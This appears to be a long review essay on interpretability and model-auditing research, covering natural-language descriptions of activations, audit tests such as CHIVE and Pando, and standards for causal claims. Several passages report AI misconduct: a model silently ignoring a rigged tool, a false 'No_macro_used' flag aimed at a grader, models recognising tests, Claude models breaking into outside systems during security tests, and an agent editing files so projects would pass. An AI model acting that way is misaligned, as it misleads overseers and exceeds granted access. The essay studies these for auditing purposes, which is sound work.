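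The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's real language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They later found such examples, which is good corroboration because the examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are true. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it stops replying in foreign languages.

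In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that instead of the tool.

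An attribution graph, which traces how a model's features contribute to an output, supported this account of where 491 came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its own. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test this interpretation of the model's motive.

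The evidence for a motive is weakest in a case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a task ruled out macros (stored sequences of commands), but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever would grade the work, but nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

The researchers studied this kind of reasoning with a toy test on a different model, Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the NLA's description of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did when they added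 a random vector.

This edit is more convincing than the earlier one that changed "rabbit" to "mouse", because the new wording doesn't contain the answer it produces. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also can't establish why Mythos Preview wrote its false flag. A more direct test would be to tell Mythos Preview that nobody will grade the script and see whether it still adds the line.

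### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that Kyle, an engineer who plans to shut it down, is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle. In one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

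Nobody can observe directly what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often the NLA reported awareness of a test, and checked whether the rate rose and fell when it should. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model graded the descriptions, and the transcript counted as aware if the grader flagged any of the 50. They then tried three manipulations:

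- Tests against real use. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering. The researchers compared activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested with activations on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
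- Realism. Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The rule needs a very low error rate because a single false alarm is enough to flag a transcript. If each token has an independent chance p of a false alarm, then

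chance of flagging the transcript = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

| False alarms per token | Transcripts flagged by mistake | Expected number in 50 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 19.8 |

An error rate of 0.1 percent per token would therefore produce about as many flags as the coding transcripts had. Real errors probably aren't independent, since one NLA describes all 50 activations and a misleading passage can affect many of them. If errors cluster in a few transcripts, the rule will flag fewer transcripts at the same error rate.

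Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them. But a grader that wrongly flagged even 3 percent of descriptions would flag 78 percent of transcripts if its errors were independent. The coding transcripts suggest that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least in conversations about code. The sample is small, though, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 2 in 50 runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A rate just above 5 percent on an evaluation could therefore still be noise.

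The rule can also miss awareness that appears in only a short passage. If 1 percent of a long response's tokens reveal it, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. On the blackmail test, remarks about being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the NLA's descriptions. Sampling explains only part of this gap, because even tokens right next to the written remarks had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

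The three manipulations show that the measure responds to how test-like a situation is. But the NLA may be describing the kind of text in front of the model, not a belief the model holds about it. The grader had to separate these, and the difference can be slight. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a well-known coding test for AI models, as awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format", although both phrases describe the format of a task. The steering result has a similar weakness because the researchers added a vector built from a statement about testing. A higher rate therefore shows that the NLA can detect that idea when someone puts it there.

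Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate only to compare tests or conditions. A rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. They acknowledge that one could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but they prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and the model might lie.

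A simpler comparison is with someone who only reads the prompts. When another copy of Claude compared the original prompts with the rewritten ones, it often judged the rewritten ones more realistic, so a measure based on the prompts alone would also have tended to move in the predicted direction.

### Finding a flaw that researchers planted

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps investigators find a hidden flaw in a model. Researchers train the flaw into the model, so they know the right answer. A person or an AI agent then looks for the flaw with or without the tool, and the difference in success is the tool's uplift.

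Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues had made for an earlier game. The model had learned to exploit reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just notice that it added chocolate to recipes.

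In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for the incriminating documents. This time, the researchers trained both an NLA and an SAE on text without those documents. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause even without access to the training data, while the SAE did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read an NLA description of it as a known reward-model bias.

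The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might not have. Its verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had also been trained on the invented documents. The same would be true in an audit of a real model, but it means that the descriptions could have come from that training instead of from the activation. The results also depended on the choice of layer, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules had undervalued.

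How much the NLA helped also depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search only the initial training text, which contained the invented documents, they did well without the NLA, and adding it didn't improve their results. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

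Tests with other planted flaws have also had positive results. The activation oracle that named a model's secret word did so in a game of this kind. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But researchers choose how to train the flaw into such a model, and that choice can affect how easy the flaw is to find.

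### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, in which AI agents look for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts and run experiments to explain it. CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
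2. Screen. Another model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Verify. A separate judge grades how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

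Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers to their questions only on the measured effects of the edits, since many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each question describes a behaviour and an edit, and includes the claim that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points for the true claims and at most 15 for the false ones.

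A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None could run the edit or change the model's activations, because that would have revealed the answer. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the predictor rated every true claim above every false one.

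| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, with more tool calls and with descriptions of more tokens. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

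The predictors did use the tools' output. On the randomNum question, an NLA description described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

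The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. Of 479 claims about edits that actually changed Gemma's behaviour, the cause appeared in the NLA's descriptions for only 3, or 0.6 percent. When the researchers checked descriptions of every token, not just the ones the predictor had chosen, the figure was still only 1.2 percent.

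Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one in 47 percent of the true claims, but also in 30 percent of the false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction made from the transcript alone raised its score by just 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the transcript.

The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made little difference, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour. When a description gave no cause, Opus may have concluded that there was none. An auditor could easily make the same mistake, because the descriptions almost never give a cause even when one exists.

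### Why planted flaws are easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues argue that narrow training often leaves ideas in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to hide the word "moon", it may represent the moon internally even while answering a question about cooking. An investigator can find such ideas by looking for ones that appear in the tool's output but not in the prompt. The chocolate recipe is a similar case, because a recipe request normally has nothing to do with reward models.

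The causes CHIVE finds are usually already in the prompt. A description that mentions "max" and "min" adds little for someone who has just read those words in the program. The predictor needs to know whether those words caused the error, and a list of what is active doesn't show that.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test differs from a real audit in ways that might hide a tool's value. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. By comparison, a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. The predictors in the main tests were also newer commercial models reading the output of smaller open ones. A tool may have had less to add there than it would when an auditor studies a model as capable as itself.

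The researchers also tested whether a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. An earlier study found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only on the narrower task of predicting whether a hint had changed an answer.

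### How much questioning alone reveals

A tool may also seem useful only because nobody tried questioning the model first. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to follow hidden rules. Each model received ten pieces of information and made a yes-or-no decision, using a rule that depended on only one to four of them. For instance, a model might say yes to a risky request only when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70.

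A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decisions. Another third learned to give a false reason that cited none of the relevant information, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, along with either the output of one tool or the model's own reason for each decision, and tried to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

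| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. Gradients and relevance patching, which both score how much each input contributed to a decision, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when the models gave false reasons or had not learned to explain themselves. SAE features and circuit tracing didn't reliably help.

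Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information that its output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

with I measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool only repeats what the auditor already knows, I is zero and so is the gain. If I is 0.005, the gain can't be more than 5 percentage points, however well the auditor uses the tool.

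The best tool, relevance patching, scored only slightly higher than a simple program that used only the ten decisions. The program tried many possible decision rules, kept those that matched the examples and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three conditions, compared with 79.7, 79.4 and 78.7 percent for relevance patching. But the program was given the form of the rule in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

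*Pando* supports the explanation of CHIVE's results. Its rules were planted, but they used information visible in every prompt, so an SAE had no out-of-place idea to reveal. According to Zhong and colleagues, gradients responded to which inputs mattered for the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which inputs were present and their values. CHIVE didn't test gradients, so it is unclear whether they would help with natural behaviour.

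### Using the tools to find hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations that other methods can then test, which makes NLAs useful even if their output shouldn't be trusted alone. They doubt, for example, that an auditor looking into the Russian replies would have thought to ask the right question. They also consider an NLA mentioning Russian unprompted to be stronger evidence than an oracle mentioning it when asked about Russian.

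Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence by describing four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asking for five possible causes. Three of the behaviours were the Russian replies, the rigged tool and the rhyme about a rabbit. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own calculations gave 24, which the NLA investigation attributed to a wrong answer that the model memorised in training. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, the published cause was each older model's first guess or among its first three.

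| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Rigged tool | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have given hints without meaning to. Still, the results weaken the claim that an auditor would have struggled to think of these explanations without the NLA.

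An auditor with several plausible causes mainly needs to find out which is right, and CHIVE found no uplift on a task of that kind. Auditors also often suspect before an audit begins that a model knows about a test or is trying to please a grader. In those cases, the NLA supports an existing hypothesis instead of suggesting a new one. Karvonen and colleagues do think the tools are useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual activity. The compute NLAs need limits this use, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

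### Why Anthropic is relying on the tools more

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks compute, now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. This research includes ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its cause.

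One reason is the concern, already raised by GPT-6 Astra, that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Another reason is that developers increasingly have to investigate real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As Lindsey notes, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

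Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. In its largest search, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. But a transcript may not settle whether a model believed it was in a simulation, or whether it would have stopped if it had known the truth.

Claims about a model's beliefs often imply that those beliefs caused its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model that bypassed a permission check thought doing so was legitimate. The report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief. They think causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence", and that auditors should confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also note that most case studies in developers' safety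 reports don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

Lindsey's reasons show why auditors need better tools, but they don't show that the current ones are reliable enough. If models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will learn less from transcripts, and tools that read activations could help more. That isn't guaranteed, though. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their test on a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the tools again gave no uplift, even though the causes of the model's behaviour were often not easy to predict from its written reasoning.

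## What the cases have in common, and what a finding should report

In each of the nine cases, researchers had an explanation that people could read and some result that seemed to support it.

| Case | Claim | Why it looked sound | What tested it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and probes | The map or probe shows what the network learned | Maps outline the object, and probes beat guessing | The same analysis on random networks | Maps that change with the network, and probe results that beat random networks |
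| Neuron labels | The neuron responds to the labelled concept | Scores of 0.8 or more on top and random texts | New texts that fit the label | Labels as search terms and hypotheses |
| Dictionary features | The features are the model's own concepts | Good reconstruction and clear labels | Random networks, half-random dictionaries, new seeds | A source of candidate concepts |
| Modular addition | The network adds by combining angles | Five frequencies account for the output | Ablation, formulas in place of neurons, matching step by step | Most of the account, with one step in dispute |
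| Indirect object circuit | 26 heads find the right name | The circuit recovers 87 percent of the logit difference | Worst-case ablations and other scoring procedures | The main heads' roles, which held up on a second task |
| Patching one direction | The model uses this direction to carry the information | The output changes as predicted | Patching the whole layer, and random networks | Some directions in the residual stream |
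| The model's own account | The text reports how the model got its answer | The steps are orderly and correct | Attribution graphs and planted hints | Reasoning as a partial record, useful for monitoring |
| Text written from activations | The text describes what the activation represents | It allows a good reconstruction | Comparing claims with the input, and editing single claims | General themes, but few specifics |
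| Audits | The tool reveals why the model acted | Its output fits the behaviour, and it finds planted flaws | Predicting the effects of edits, compared with reading the transcript | Hypotheses that other evidence can confirm |

Modular addition has the best-supported explanation and one of the smallest networks, which made exhaustive testing possible.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often treat as one:

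- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample, random seed or setting.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the quantity that researchers measured is not the one their claim is about.

The most common problem in these nine cases is a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. A heat map can trace the edges in a photo, and a probe's accuracy depends on what can be read from the model's activations, not on what the model uses. A description of an activation can score well because it identifies the activation, even if the description is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 describes a standard way to add, which is not how Haiku did it. In the audits, the tools' output mostly reflected what was active, which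 was easy to mistake for the cause of the behaviour. More data would not have fixed any of these problems, because the measurements could be accurate and still not support the claim, so researchers have to change either the experiment or the claim.

Non-identifiability explains why the small XOR network had thousands of valid explanations, and why an NLA warm-started on implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. The first is underspecification, where the data fit more than one explanation. It mainly affects heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, such as GPT-2's name movers and their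 backups. The remedy is to run more varied interventions.

Estimation error is clearest in automatic circuit searches, which often return a different circuit for a new sample of prompts. Disagreement between sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds is harder to classify. Their dictionaries overlapped more with longer training, which suggests estimation error, but overlapped less as the dictionaries grew, so some of the disagreement may be between equally good dictionaries.

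Misspecification is hard to prove, because a poor fit may only mean that nobody has found the best explanation yet. A likely example of misspecification is a short label for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Another is the latest account of group multiplication, which did not fit many of the trained networks.

The work on modular addition largely avoided a mismatch between claim and test because the researchers tested the series of steps they had claimed. Even so, whether the middle step passed depended on how closely the values had to match.

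### An explanation as a set of answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the real one. Researchers first choose three things:

- The questions, with a weight for each. A question can be about normal behaviour or about an intervention, such as what the network would output with one neuron held at zero.
- The kinds of explanation they will consider, such as linear probes or subsets of attention heads.
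- An error measure D, which is the distance between two answers.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

L(e) = E[D(true answer, explanation's answer)]

The true answer comes from running the network. If the lowest achievable risk is high, the problem is misspecification. If incompatible explanations share the lowest risk, the questions aren't enough to tell which is correct. Several familiar scores are special cases of this formula. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted swaps between inputs and each wrong answer counts as 1.

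In the indirect object case, the explanations are sets of heads, and the error is the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. When the only question is about ordinary sentences, the simpler of the two published circuits has a smaller error than the full one (0.1 against 0.46). But the simpler circuit failed more easily when Wang and colleagues added questions about what happens after damage. The ranking of the two circuits therefore depends on which questions are included.

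A smaller example from the paper shows why. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An explanation names the parts that matter and treats the others as stuck at 0. The second column of the table covers only normal runs. The third column gives equal weight to five conditions: a normal run, A set to 0, A set to 1, B set to 0 and B set to 1.

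| Explanation | Risk, normal runs only | Risk, five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part matters | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both matter | 0 | 0 |

On normal runs, three explanations predict the output perfectly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" tie, and both leave out half of the mechanism. The interventions show which explanation is right. Setting B to 1 makes the output always 1, but "only A" still predicts X. Setting A to 0 leaves the output at X, because B supplies it, but "only A" predicts 0. "Only A" is wrong half the time under each of these interventions, so its risk, averaged over all five questions, is 0.2.

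Adding questions may reduce the number of perfect explanations but can never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival mechanisms. Researchers could also choose questions that favour the explanation they already prefer. The framework doesn't prevent this, but readers can see the choice of questions if researchers have to state it.

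### Evidence for each kind of claim

The loan network at the start illustrated five kinds of claim, which need increasingly different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Accuracy on new data, compared with a suitable null model | Low: mostly saved activations and extra model runs |
| The model uses it | An edit with the predicted effect, compared with a matched edit that lacks the information | Low to medium: several runs per prompt |
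| A component carries out a step | Correct predictions about new inputs and edits, including inputs on which it should do nothing | Medium to high: tests designed for each component |
| This is the whole mechanism | Tests after damage, a second search method, and a search for rival explanations | Very high, and usually impossible to complete in a large model |
| The explanation is useful | Better results than the best simple method with the same information | Medium to high: many cases with known answers |

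The checks in the first row take so little compute that there is little excuse for skipping them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotating the activations, randomising one block of the network or shuffling the labels takes at most one extra run of the model and no retraining. Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored.

A search for a mechanism can take far longer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which months of intensive work produced only a partial account of how the model did one task. Tests of usefulness can also require many answers. In the CHIVE audit test, establishing what caused one behaviour took 180 to 480 answers, with 30 for each version of the prompt.

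The same standards apply to explanations in words. If a chain of thought or an activation description names a cause, the way to test whether the model used that cause is to edit the prompt or the activations.

Researchers often move from one row to another without noticing. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, traces how this happens. An experiment shows that removing some heads changes the output. The researchers name the heads after what they seem to do, and a few sentences later they write that the model "computes" something with them. The guide points out that ablation alone can't show what a component represents, however many times someone repeats it. It recommends writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" until at least two different search procedures agree, and reporting how much of the tested data a claim covers. For instance, researchers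 described copy suppression as the "main role" of one GPT-2 head because it accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on a chosen set of texts, leaving 23.1 percent unexplained.

A finding should therefore state the model and the inputs, the kind of explanation the researchers looked for, the remaining error, the uncertainty, the comparison system, and any rivals that fit as well. For the indirect object circuit, a careful summary might read as follows:

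> A circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovers 87 percent of the model's average logit difference on generated sentences with two names. The test held the other heads at their average output over sentences with three unrelated names and left all feed-forward layers in place. A search for the most damaging removals found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, so the circuit is incomplete. Other circuits may fit equally well.

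This is less memorable than "we found how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object", but a reader can tell from it which further claims would need new evidence.

### Making authors state their assumptions

Lin and Liu want conferences to require such statements, which economists already expect in papers that claim one thing causes another. Authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

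Two audits support the proposal. In the first, one person examined ten well-known papers and searched their main text. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. Under a strict rule, 19 of the 30 used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and under a looser rule, 26 did.

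The second audit is weaker than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. They often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers were not a random sample, so the results can't show how common the problem is in the field.

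The rule would have helped most with patching a single direction. Authors would have had to state the assumption that the patch does not open a dormant route, and a reviewer could then have asked for a test. The rule would also have exposed the assumption that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's own features rather than one of many possible sets. It would have added less to the indirect object study. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not dealing with the dormant-route problem, but Makelov and colleagues raised it a year after that study appeared. Wang and colleagues had also tested completeness and published the large gap they found. The rule might not apply to heat maps at all, because authors can avoid it by not using causal language.

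### Checking research by running its code

A reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the code does what the paper says. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings extend to new data, models or related tasks. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects: ten written by people, ten in which AI agents repeated published studies, and ten in which AI agents explored open questions.

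The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human judges found, and reported 51 more. It agreed with the judges on more than 80 percent of the checks. Agreement averaged about 45 percent for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The judges averaged 2.2 hours per project. The agent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

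In one project, an AI agent tried to repeat the indirect object study and concluded that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In another, removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. In a third, the score reported for a full dataset came from only the first 20 examples.

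These are serious errors, but the total of 51 extra failures should be treated with some caution. The three judges were authors of the study, and each project was examined by only one of them. Many disagreements concerned repeated code, which the agent marked as a fault and the judges didn't. The agent also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises the count. In early trials it sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

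Running the code would have caught few of the mistakes in the nine cases. The misleading heat maps and the high scores of sparse autoencoders on random networks are both reproducible, and repeating a measurement doesn't show whether it measures what it is supposed to. The test on new data is more relevant, since it could have revealed that the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changes from one collection of text to another.

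### Keeping corrections with the claims

Corrections often exist but don't reach the people who cite the original result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for failed replications, small follow-up experiments and comments that wouldn't make a paper on their own. Researchers would use this material to write and revise shared guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

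The main example is the dispute over group multiplication. Another is a comment on a blog post about the indirect object circuit, in which a researcher reported that causal scrubbing recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, far less than the published faithfulness score of 87 percent might suggest. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the results, and few people who cite the published score are likely to have seen them.

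The platform might have brought such evidence, and the debate about sparse autoencoders on random networks, to readers sooner. But it could not have replaced the tests, because someone still has to think of a control and run it. The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active users and that researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work. They suggest public reviewing records and credit for partial contributions, but nobody has tested whether these would be enough.

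### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers also disagree about what kind of explanation is worth looking for. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. On this realist view, an explanation is right or wrong depending on whether it matches what is in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the true mechanism, so non-identifiability matters whether or not such a mechanism exists.

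Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, makes a practical case for fully understanding models. When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming, looking inside may be the only way to tell them apart. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to predict when it will stop working on a new kind of model. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests but thinks researchers should keep raising their standards. As a sign of progress, Gao cites new circuits that explain behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the indirect object circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. But the new circuits come from models trained to be sparse, so they don't yet explain ordinary ones. One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large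 model in mind, and that backup heads make even partial explanations unreliable.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Nanda and colleagues, argues for judging research by its results on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, and felt it learned far more once it tested the autoencoders on practical problems. It now recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and using complex ones only if those fail.

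Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the auditors subtracted a vector for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The auditors got this result without a full account of the model. But a steering vector can also change behaviour through side effects, which Google DeepMind names as a central difficulty. Pragmatists therefore still need controls, such as random vectors of the same length, and tasks that represent the real problem well. A lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss lies from a model that doesn't write this.

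A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that this approach would discourage important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a concrete test at the end. It sees full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to abandon it.

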